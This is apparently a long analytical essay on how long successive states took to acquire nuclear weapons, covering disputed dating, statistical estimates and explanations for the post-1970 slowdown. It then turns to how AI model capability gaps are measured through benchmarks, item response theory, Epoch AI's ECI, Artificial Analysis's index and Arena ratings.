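Israel has never acknowledged a test. Jo and Gartzke date its possession to 1966, when it was ready to assemble all the necessary components. They also cite the historian Avner Cohen, who concluded from interviews that Israel got its first device in 1967 and deployed weapons in 1969. The start is less certain. Jo and Gartzke choose 1955, on what they call circumstantial evidence, because Israel was then recruiting scientists for a secret national project. *nuclearWeaponStates* dates the start to 10 March 1949, the end of the first Arab–Israeli war, because Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion was reportedly almost obsessed with getting the bomb. That is evidence of a motive, but there may have been no programme in the six years this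 date adds. Depending on the dates used, Israel took from 11 years (1955 to 1966) to 20 years (1949 to 1969).

South Africa's end date is easier to set, since Jo and Gartzke date its first weapon to 1979. Its start date depends on whose decision counts. In 1971 the Minister of Mines let the Atomic Energy Board investigate nuclear explosives, and in 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster told the board to develop them. Jo and Gartzke use 1971, which makes the time to a first weapon eight years. Under their own rule about the highest decision-maker, the start would be 1974 and the time five years. They also write that the board "tested a nuclear device" in May 1974, but this cannot mean a nuclear explosion if the country had no weapon until 1979. Searching the codebook for the word "test" could therefore easily produce the wrong end date.

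If a programme counts as successful only once the state tests a weapon, neither Israel nor South Africa ever succeeded. Israel's programme would be a censored case of more than seventy years, and South Africa's would be censored in 1990, when the government ordered officials to dismantle the bombs. A Kaplan-Meier estimate would then count two states that had built weapons as not yet having done so, making followers look much slower than they were.

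### What the disagreements do to statistical results

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, review the statistical research on nuclear proliferation and list ambiguous start and completion dates as the first of five serious problems. They criticise researchers for rarely checking whether a finding holds with other plausible dates, and for often choosing data sets for convenience. They also caution against hastily applying the results to policy.

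Such checks matter because so few states have succeeded. Jo and Gartzke's data on nuclear capability cover 8,278 country-years (one country observed for one year) but list only nine states that acquired weapons. A researcher might ask whether the NPT, concluded in 1968, made acquisition less likely. Israel acquired weapons before the treaty if the end date is 1966 or 1967, but after it if the end date is 1969, so the choice of date changes which side of the comparison one of the nine cases falls on. The Soviet start date similarly affects a study of whether states seek the bomb because a rival has one. If the programme started in August 1945, the answer would seem to be yes, but if it started in February 1943, no rival had a bomb yet.

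Some findings change little when a different set of dates is used. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* supports a study of how well American intelligence estimates from 1957 to 1966 judged which countries would seek nuclear weapons. With Singh and Way's codings, the figures in the appendix imply that about 78 per cent of the assessments were correct. With Bleek's codings, the share fell to 75 per cent, and the estimates still improved greatly after 1958. This offers only limited reassurance, because the estimates looked ten years ahead by default, so moving a start date by a year or two would rarely turn a correct forecast into a wrong one. A study of durations is more sensitive, because an error of one year in a start or end date changes the measured duration by a year.

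### Choosing dates for a question

To estimate how fast a determined rival could build a bomb, an analyst should count from when leaders gave the order and supplied the resources to the first working device. The count then starts in August 1945 for the Soviet Union and in 1974 for South Africa. The analyst should also record how much work the state had already done by that date, because the next rival may not have the same head start.

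An intelligence service cares about how much warning it will get, so Jo and Gartzke's rule about visible activity suits it better than a start date based on a secret decision that outsiders may learn of decades later. For officials who control exports of enrichment equipment, the useful end date is when a state has enough fissile material for its first bomb, since by then their controls have failed. Military planners care most about when a rival could deliver a weapon. For researchers who study why states want the bomb, the dates of exploration and pursuit matter more than the date of success.

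A country's time behind the leader depends only on the choice of end date, not on the start date. That choice can change which country is ahead. Pakistan was 24 years behind India by date of first nuclear test, but a year ahead by Jo and Gartzke's dates for possession.

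## How long successive nuclear states took

The order in which India and Pakistan got the bomb depends on the end date chosen, so a comparison of many states needs to define the end date the same way for all of them. In the table below, each programme ends at its first nuclear test. The start years come from Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), which mostly follows Singh and Way and counts from a state's decision to pursue a bomb. The durations are differences between calendar years, so any of them could be off by almost a year.

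| State | Start year in Hymans | First test | Programme duration | Years after the first US test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 16 July 1945 | 3 years | 0 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years | 4.1 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 3 October 1952 | 6 years | 7.2 |
| France | 1954 | 13 February 1960 | 6 years | 14.6 |
| China | 1955 | 16 October 1964 | 9 years | 19.3 |
| India | 1964 | 18 May 1974 | 10 years | 28.8 |
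| Pakistan | 1972 | 28 May 1998 | 26 years | 52.9 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 9 October 2006 | 26 years | 61.2 |

The last column rises from row to row only because the rows are in order of date. It would still rise if every programme had taken exactly five years, so it does not show whether the bomb became harder to build. France began about nine years after the American test and needed six more, while North Korea began 35 years after the test and needed 26. Britain and France took equally long, but France tested its first bomb more than seven years after Britain.

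The last column shows that, counting only states that had tested a bomb, the United States was the only nuclear power for 4.1 years, and four other states had joined it after twenty years. The durations show how long each state took once it had decided to build a bomb. The first six are between three and ten years, and the last two are both 26 years.

The last two figures are uncertain. Pakistan probably had a usable weapon many years before it tested one. Hymans considers North Korea's 2006 test a failure and counts to its second test, in 2009, which gives 29 years.

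### The slowdown after 1970

Many specialists expected later programmes to go faster, because the science had become public and the equipment easier to buy. Hymans cites Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked in the American nuclear programme. In a 2009 history of nuclear weapons, they wrote that any well-industrialised society with enough money and determination could get the bomb in less than three years.

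Hymans found instead that later projects took longer and failed more often. Of the 17 dedicated weapons projects he counts, seven began before 1970, and all seven succeeded. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, three succeeded, six failed, and Iran's was still undecided. The successful projects took about seven years on average if they began before 1970 and about 17 if they began later.

His list differs from the table because it includes Israel and South Africa, which built weapons without an acknowledged test, and because it ends Pakistan's project in 1990 instead of 1998. These are the ten later projects, with the durations shown in his chart:

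| State | Start year | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Succeeded |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Succeeded |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Succeeded |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 | Undecided when Hymans wrote |
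| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

The average of 17 years comes from three very different durations of 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa was faster than the average early state. Hymans's seven bars for the early projects, which include 15 years for Israel, average 7.6 years, slightly more than his rounded figure.

Hymans made four changes to Singh and Way's codings that could have biased the result. He removed Argentina, which he believes never had a weapons project, added Yugoslavia and Syria, which both failed, and set the date of North Korea's success. Without the first three changes, three of nine later projects succeeded instead of three of ten, so those changes barely affect the success rate. Dating Pakistan's first weapon to 1987, as Jo and Gartzke do, and North Korea's to 2006 would lower the average for later projects to about 15 years, still twice the average for early ones.

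### Counting the programmes that never finished

An average of only the successful projects leaves out seven of the ten later ones, including Libya's, which ran for 33 years without producing a weapon. The simplest way to include them is to measure the share of all projects that succeeded within ten years of starting. Six of the seven early projects did, but only South Africa's did among the ten later ones.

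The unfinished projects are censored cases, so a Kaplan-Meier estimate can use the years that each one ran. South Africa succeeded after 5 years, which left 90 per cent of the later projects without a bomb. Five others then stopped, leaving four still running when Pakistan succeeded at 18 years, and the estimated share without a bomb fell to 67.5 per cent. Only North Korea and Libya were still running when North Korea succeeded at 29 years, and the share fell to 34 per cent. The estimated median time to a bomb is 29 years, compared with 18 for the three successes alone.

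That median depends almost entirely on North Korea. A cruder calculation uses all the data, including unfinished projects, and divides the total years of work by the number of successes. The early states worked for a combined 53 years and succeeded seven times, or once every 7.6 years. The later states worked for 159 years and succeeded three times, or once every 53 years. Per year of work, the later states therefore succeeded one-seventh as often, although successful projects took only a little over twice as long after 1970.

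Both calculations are probably too generous to the later states, because a government is more likely to give up on a project that is going badly. This may be true even of Iraq, although the Gulf War of 1991 interrupted its work. Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that Saddam Hussein had basically given up on his nuclear scientists by then. He did not wait for a bomb before invading Kuwait, and his regime made its top nuclear workers stay in their facilities as human shields when the bombing started.

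Sweden is missing from Hymans's list altogether. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, counts it among the states that never got beyond exploration, along with Japan, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he attributes this largely to weak motivation, though he notes that Sweden's programme was much more advanced than Japan's early research. Sweden did most of this work in the 1950s and 1960s, so if the work counts as a programme, it was an early failure and the record before 1970 is no longer perfect.

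Whether a project is classed as exploration or pursuit may depend on its outcome. Hymans suspects that Singh and Way classed Yugoslavia's 1974 project as exploration because it failed, even though President Tito had directly ordered a bomb. If coders tend to demote failed projects, pursuits will look faster and more successful overall than they were. Hymans reclassified Yugoslavia's second attempt as pursuit but left its first, which began in the 1950s, as exploration. Egypt's underfunded effort of the 1960s might also be reclassified. Counting Sweden, Egypt and Yugoslavia's first attempt as pursuits would make the early record seven successes out of ten. The same broader standard would also add later failures, such as Argentina's.

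### Why later programmes did worse

Hymans himself blames bad management. A bomb project needs thousands of skilled people to cooperate on difficult work, and he argues that they do it well only if their leaders respect their professional judgement. The governments of the first four nuclear states respected it, including Stalin's Soviet Union, where the physicists kept much of their autonomy. Most later projects took place in what Hymans, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, calls neopatrimonial states. A ruler in such a state can easily override officials and experts, and the more he wants a bomb, the more likely he is to interfere.

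Iraq is the main example in *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), which describes how Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear programme in the mid-1980s and made rival teams repeat one another's work. Mahdi Obeidi led the work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. In 1987 Kamel asked him how long the first one would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so and told Kamel one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over roughly ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

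Research into the Iraqi and Libyan programmes gives this account some independent support. According to War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, both dictators weakened formal state institutions to keep power for themselves, which left them few means of managing a complex technical project. Montgomery also cites several studies suggesting that personalist regimes seek nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but succeed less often.

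The theory is hard to test fairly, however, because historians judge how well a programme was run when they already know how it ended. Hymans concedes that nobody can measure the quality of state institutions precisely, and China shows how much this leaves to interpretation. Mao Zedong's rule was extremely personal, yet China had a bomb in nine years, or in about half a decade according to a Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book (2013). Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and valued expertise above political loyalty, and he calls China the exception that proves the rule. A sceptic could call it a counterexample, because if one gifted general can make up for weak institutions, institutions matter less than the theory claims.

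A simpler explanation is that the most capable states went first. Some that could have followed, such as Sweden and West Germany, decided not to, so the later entrants were mostly states with less industry. Hymans replies that money did not decide the outcome. The states that built the bomb were on average poorer when they started than the states that failed. China succeeded despite starting during a famine, while Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil wealth. Experience with nuclear technology did not decide the outcome either, since most later states had run a research reactor for years before they began and the first three had not.

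But income is a poor measure of what an oil state can manufacture. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used a more direct measure: whether a country made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Among states that already had weapons programmes, he estimates that those that met this threshold were about 26 times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year. So few states succeeded that the exact multiple deserves little trust, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that economic development hardly matters. States with a strong industrial base also tend to have competent bureaucracies, and 17 projects are too few to separate their effects.

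Hymans argues that inspections and export controls became strict too late to explain the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most states to accept inspections, and supplier states restrict what they sell. But inspectors and exporters became strict only in the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began, when inspectors and Western intelligence had already missed Iraq's large secret programme. On his dates, six of the ten later projects had succeeded or stopped by 1991, so strict controls could have slowed only those of Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria.

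This objection is weaker if sellers had already become more careful by the 1970s. Eliza Gheorghe, who studies the nuclear trade at Bilkent University, describes intense competition among suppliers in the free market that emerged in the 1950s, and says that market played a key role in India's programme. India started in 1964, when it could still benefit from that competition. A state that started ten years later may have found it harder to buy the same things, even if the formal rules were weak.

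Sabotage and air strikes have a mixed record of slowing nuclear programs. According to Montgomery, knowledge of Iran's centrifuge design helped those who sabotaged its uranium production, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. Israel's 2007 air raid apparently set Syria's nuclear program back severely. But Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq came before Iraq's dedicated weapons project and helped provoke it.

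Some programmes may have been slow on purpose. A state can keep the option of a bomb open without hurrying to build one, a strategy that the political scientist Vipin Narang calls hedging. A long duration then reflects the state's patience rather than its ability. Montgomery thinks Brazil lacked a clear reason to go further, and that Libya may have wanted its programme partly as a bargaining chip. Hymans believes the causation usually runs the other way, and leaders lose interest because the work goes badly. He also points to France, whose programme did well despite lukewarm support from its leaders. Even without Brazil and Libya, only three of the other eight later projects succeeded, so hedging by those two cannot account for most of the change.

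The choice of technology also delayed some states by years. Pakistan first planned a simple centrifuge with one short rotor, then switched to a longer design with several rotors joined by flexible bellows. The longer design vibrates violently at certain speeds that it must pass through to reach its working speed. Montgomery reports an estimate by Scott Kemp, who studies centrifuge programmes, that Pakistan's eventual design took six years to complete. States that developed the simpler kind on their own needed an average of two. Without those four extra years, Pakistan's programme would still have taken 14 years, about twice the early average. The choice between uranium and plutonium does not seem to explain much either, since the Manhattan Project pursued both and finished them at almost the same time.

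Bad management can also lead to bad technical choices. According to Kroenig, Iraq tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers before it settled on separating uranium with electromagnets. Hymans blames some of this kind of waste on Kamel, who demanded drastic technical changes whenever progress seemed to stall. Pakistan's more difficult centrifuge came from plans that Abdul Qadeer Khan had stolen from the European company Urenco.

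### Whether foreign help speeds a programme

Kroenig argues that a state is much more likely to get a bomb if a more advanced nuclear state helps it. He counts three kinds of "sensitive" assistance: help designing or building the weapon, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help building plants that can produce such material. He does not count ordinary power reactors or scientific exchanges. His data run from 1945 to 2000 and include 12 recipients.

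Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised the chance that a state without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year by 711 per cent, to about eight times what it would otherwise be. Some of this could reflect motive, since a state that badly wants a bomb is also more likely to seek help. When he looked only at states with weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent, to a little over four times the chance without assistance. He also compared recipients with similar states that had received none, and found an even larger effect. The result held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time.

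Foreign help could save time by giving the recipient the supplier's experience as well as equipment. France built Israel a large reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, gave it a weapon design and let Israelis observe French tests. China gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a bomb design, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant they had supplied was fully working.

Despite their higher estimated yearly chance of success, states that received help took longer on average to acquire weapons. Kroenig counts nine states that acquired weapons by 2000, of which China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive assistance. On Hymans's dates, those three took 9, 15 and 18 years, an average of 14. The other six averaged less than six years. This does not show that help slowed anyone down, because the states that look for help are often the least able to manage alone. But the case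 that help speeds states up depends on Kroenig's statistical adjustments, which he had to make with only three successful recipients.

Kroenig's cases also don't all fit his argument neatly. He writes that Egypt's nuclear ambitions failed because suppliers turned it away, but he lists Egypt as a recipient of French help with plutonium in 1980. Eight of the 12 recipients on his list had no nuclear weapons when he wrote.

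Montgomery argues that foreign technology can slow a programme, and tests this against Khan's network. Khan stole plans for a centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the designers had chosen certain materials and tolerances. When Pakistan dropped its simpler design in favour of Khan's, it also had to change the rest of its enrichment plans. Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya and Iran, which also had difficulties with it. Iran recognised that the design was poor but could not test its first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Libya bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

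Of the Khan network's customers, North Korea did best from its purchases. It chose a better Pakistani centrifuge model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Montgomery concludes that Khan's help did not materially speed up that test.

The purchases also made programmes easier to find. Because all the customers used the same parts, British and American intelligence could follow shipments. In 2003 they tracked cargo from the factory and had the ship carrying it to Libya intercepted. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation overall. His evidence does not establish this, since nobody knows how Iran or Libya would have fared with their own designs.

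The two positions mostly concern different kinds of help, so they conflict less than they seem to. In Kroenig's clearest examples of success, a foreign government built plants and trained people over several years. In Montgomery's examples of failure, programmes had stolen drawings and black-market parts but lacked the people who knew how to use them. Pakistan had both kinds of help, and probably lost time through Khan's plans and gained some through Chinese uranium and the Chinese design. Hymans adds that foreign help can make a programme much faster only if the programme is well run.

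### From fission to fusion

Measuring a later step avoids the disputes over start dates. This step runs from a state's first nuclear test to its first test of a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, and both tests have known dates. In a two-stage weapon, a fission explosion compresses and ignites a separate stage that contains fusion fuel.

| State | First fission test | First two-stage test | Interval | Years after the first US two-stage test |
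|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 88 months | 0 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 75 months | 3.1 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1957 | 61 months | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 102 months | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 32 months | 14.6 |

China was the slowest of these five to build a fission weapon but by far the fastest to go from that to a thermonuclear one. It tested its first fission bomb more than four and a half years after France did, but its first hydrogen bomb 14 months before France. A state's speed at one stage is evidently a poor guide to its speed at the next.

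China tested a hydrogen bomb a year into the Cultural Revolution, which also casts some doubt on one of Hymans's arguments. He thinks that if China had not built its first atomic bomb before the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, it probably would not have had one by the time the turmoil ended a decade later, because its best scientists would have been sent to work on farms. The hydrogen bomb test does not refute him, since China's weapons scientists may have been protected because they had already succeeded once.

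Even with cleaner dates, deciding which test to count takes some judgement. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a single-stage bomb that burned some fusion fuel. Counting that test would shorten the Soviet interval to 48 months. Britain tested a two-stage device with a disappointing yield in May 1957, six months before the test in the table. The interval also includes any time when a state was not trying very hard. President Truman did not order work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead until January 1950, and the United States then took 33 months, almost the same as China.

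The measure also covers few states. India announced a thermonuclear test in May 1998, 24 years after its first explosion, but outside experts dispute whether it worked properly. North Korea announced one in September 2017, almost 11 years after its first test, but outsiders cannot confirm the design. Pakistan has not claimed one. If these states are left out, the measure has the same bias as an average over successful programmes and cannot show whether later states also took longer over this step.

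### What eight successes can support

The eight programmes in the first table took a mean of just over 11 years. Without Pakistan and North Korea, the mean is a little over six. No formula can determine which is the better estimate for another state, because that depends on whether the state resembles those two or the other six.

If Hymans's list is right, chance is unlikely to explain the change in success rates. If the 10 successes had fallen at random among his 17 projects, all seven early ones would have succeeded only about once in 160 times. The evidence for a falling success rate is much weaker if one counts half-hearted efforts. Adding Sweden, Egypt and Yugoslavia's first attempt to the early failures, and Argentina to the later ones, means that seven of 10 early projects succeeded, compared with three of 11 later ones. Chance would produce a difference at least that large in the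 same direction about once in 16 times.

The increase in how long successful projects took is even less certain. Of the 120 ways to pick three of Hymans's ten successful durations, eight give an average at least as high as the later states' average. A difference as large as the one between seven and 17 years would therefore arise by chance about once in 15 times. This calculation also assumes that the programmes were independent, but Britain had worked with the Americans, China had Soviet help and Pakistan had Chinese help.

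The causes are harder to establish than the change itself. After 1970, most new programmes belonged to states with weaker institutions and less industry, and all of them began after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The explanations mostly predict the same thing for the same states, so only the exceptions can separate them, and there are very few. The most useful is South Africa, which started late but still finished in five years. This suggests that no obstacle common to all later programmes was decisive. But the five years are counted from 1974. Counted from 1971, South Africa was slightly slower than the average early programme.

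## Putting AI models on one scale

Nuclear tests have known dates, but lags in AI are measured using benchmark scores, and a single benchmark rarely provides useful thresholds for long. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Once a benchmark is saturated, the best models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer shows which of them is better.

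The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, compared five leading models in the summer of 2026. The table gives their percentage scores on four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
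| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench, but all five models scored between 97 and 100 per cent on the mathematics contest. The contest has 30 problems, so the highest and lowest scores differ by less than one problem. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on the contest despite scoring 19 points lower on PortBench. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt it took from Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, so the prompt probably affected contest scores more than the choice of model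 did.

A benchmark can also be so hard that it can't distinguish between models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and its much better successor, GPT-2, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Other benchmarks are too easy: o1 and the stronger o3 would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. No single benchmark covers the range from GPT-2 to o3, so a long record of progress has to combine several.

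### Ability minus difficulty

Schools have a similar problem when they want to compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory solves it by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI applies the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, to AI. Each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

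chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the odds are simply e^(ability − difficulty). For its charts, CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to tenfold odds:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

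A 200-point lead is half of 400, so it multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The table shows this calculation for three invented models and three tasks.

| Task difficulty | Model at 1,400 | Model at 1,600 | Model at 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 1,600 | 24.0% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| 2,400 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.1% |

Each step to the right multiplies the odds by 3.2. This adds 26 percentage points per step on the middle task, but about two at most on the easy and hard tasks. A test with a few dozen questions can't reliably distinguish 99.0 from 99.7 per cent. In CAISI's results, the mathematics contest resembles the top row and PortBench resembles the middle one.

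CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The method also works when some results are missing. For example, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of a set of hacking challenges and used the method to estimate a score of 32 per cent on the full set.

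In the one-parameter model, difficulty cancels out, so the ratio between two models' odds must be the same on every task. CAISI's scores allow a rough check. On PortBench, Mythos Preview's odds were 5.6 times those of GLM-5.2, a lead of 300 points. On GPQA Diamond they were only 1.2 times as high, a lead of 36 points. The check is rough because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which shrinks the ratio, and because flawed questions can keep good models from reaching 100 per cent. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a model's overall ability is a compromise between tests that give different results. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts results well.

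### From benchmark scores to the ECI

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind Epoch AI's index, the ECI. It adds a second parameter for each benchmark, a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent. WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills on unusual data, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. The steeper benchmark separates models of similar ability better but saturates sooner. The change in the odds of success per ECI point also depends on the benchmark, so multiplying the odds by ten takes 11 points on ARC-AGI and 29 on WeirdML.

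Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that share no benchmarks, provided they are linked through other models' scores. Suppose an old model was tested only on old benchmarks and a new one only on new benchmarks. If a third model was tested on both kinds, its scores show how much harder the new benchmarks are.

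Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score, whereas CAISI uses results on individual questions. Those results are often unavailable, so using averages lets Ho and colleagues include more benchmarks, but it also makes each benchmark's weight somewhat arbitrary. Splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves would about double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same.

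The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing two points, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It says it may revisit these points as new models and benchmarks arrive.

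Epoch AI has also changed how it fits the index. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which finds the single set of values that best fits the observed scores. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent, where scores are most informative.

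Each new edition re-estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. In Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-5.2 was narrowly ahead, with 153.3 to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. The earlier analysis also included models from before 2023, but Epoch AI found that adding them hardly changed the rankings. Anyone calculating a lag should therefore use scores from a single edition.

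Some outside evidence suggests the scale measures something real. METR, a research organisation, estimates each model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts time horizon from ability, using about 60 per cent of the models with a known time horizon, and checked it on the rest. Ability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the individual benchmarks with enough data. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

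### The pace of the frontier and the margin of error

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year. This is the slope of a line fitted to the 13 reasoning models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026. Its older estimate was about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. For that estimate, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the models that set records from December 2021 to December 2025, and estimated the date of the bend from the data.

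Ho and colleagues' original scale gives a similar answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 on it, GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the frontier rose by 0.55 a year. The two models are 0.84 apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.55 a year is about 13 ECI points a year. This is only a partial check, because both scales use Epoch AI's collection of scores.

The recent pace is better established than the date of the speed-up. Epoch AI's older estimate has a 90 per cent interval of 13 to 18 points a year for the pace, but the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Ho and colleagues also found a speed-up in April 2024, but when they tested their method on simulated data without one, it still reported a speed-up 38 per cent of the time on average.

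Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's September 2026 table gives GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.0 to 164.9. That range of almost 6 points equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year. The next record holder, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, so the data hardly show which of the two is better. The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from 140.5 to 157.8, covers more than a year of frontier progress.

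These intervals describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no margin of error because Epoch AI fixes their scores. GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, has an interval only 2.3 points wide. Models well above 150 probably share part of their error, since an error in the distance between the two fixed points stretches the scale for all of them. The difference between two recent models may therefore be more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

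### An average of chosen tests

Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach in its Intelligence Index, which averages the results of a chosen set of tests. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the index combined ten tests of economically useful tasks, such as programming in a computer terminal and using software tools to serve customers.

An average is easy to check and doesn't depend on a statistical model, but it gives every percentage point on a test the same weight. If ten tests count equally, a model gains one index point by improving from 50 to 60 per cent on one of them, or from 89 to 99. On CAISI's scale, if the tasks are equally difficult, the first improvement is worth 70 points and the second 435. Neither treatment is obviously right, because the last few questions a model gets wrong may be hard or may have wrong answer keys.

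Saturated tests also shrink the gaps between leading models in an average. If five of the ten tests no longer separate those models, averaging all ten halves the gap measured on the other five. The company can replace the old tests, but then scores from before and after the change are not comparable. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Terminal-Bench Hard and Tau2-bench Telecom among the tests in the index. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) was reporting results on Terminal-Bench v2.1 and 𝜏³-Banking, newer tests from the same two families. Item response theory can connect old and new tests through models tested on both, but with a plain average the company has to run the old models on the new tests.

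The index score also depends on how a model is run. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65 at its second-highest effort setting, which cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at the highest. Fable 5's safety filters blocked some requests, and the older Opus 4.8 answered about 8 per cent of the tasks instead. Fable 5's score is therefore a fair measure of what a customer would get, but not of the model's ability alone.

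### Ratings from users' votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, does not use a fixed set of tasks. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the same kind of formula that chess federations use for players:

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 400)

Arena's formula is the same as CAISI's, with a rival model in place of the task. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 400 means winning ten votes for each one lost. The two kinds of points are not interchangeable, because Arena's measure the odds of winning a visitor's vote and CAISI's measure the odds of solving a task.

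Arena's ratings can lose much of their power to separate models, even though they have no maximum and visitors can bring harder requests as models improve. If most visitors ask for things that every good model does well, votes between those models become nearly random and their ratings bunch together. Visitors may also prefer a confident, well-presented answer to a correct one, especially if they cannot check it. Arena adjusts for length and formatting, but such adjustments cannot determine whether an answer was correct.

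The votes measure only how models compare with one another. If every model improved equally, the ratings would not change, so tracking progress over time requires keeping some older models in the comparison. Epoch AI leaves ratings of this kind out of the ECI because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis does include one such rating, from GDPval-AA, a test of real-world office work, but has to convert it before averaging it with percentages.

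### When one number misleads

All these scales rank models in a single order, which works best when the same models tend to do well at everything, as they largely do. Ho and colleagues found that a model's single ability score explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40.

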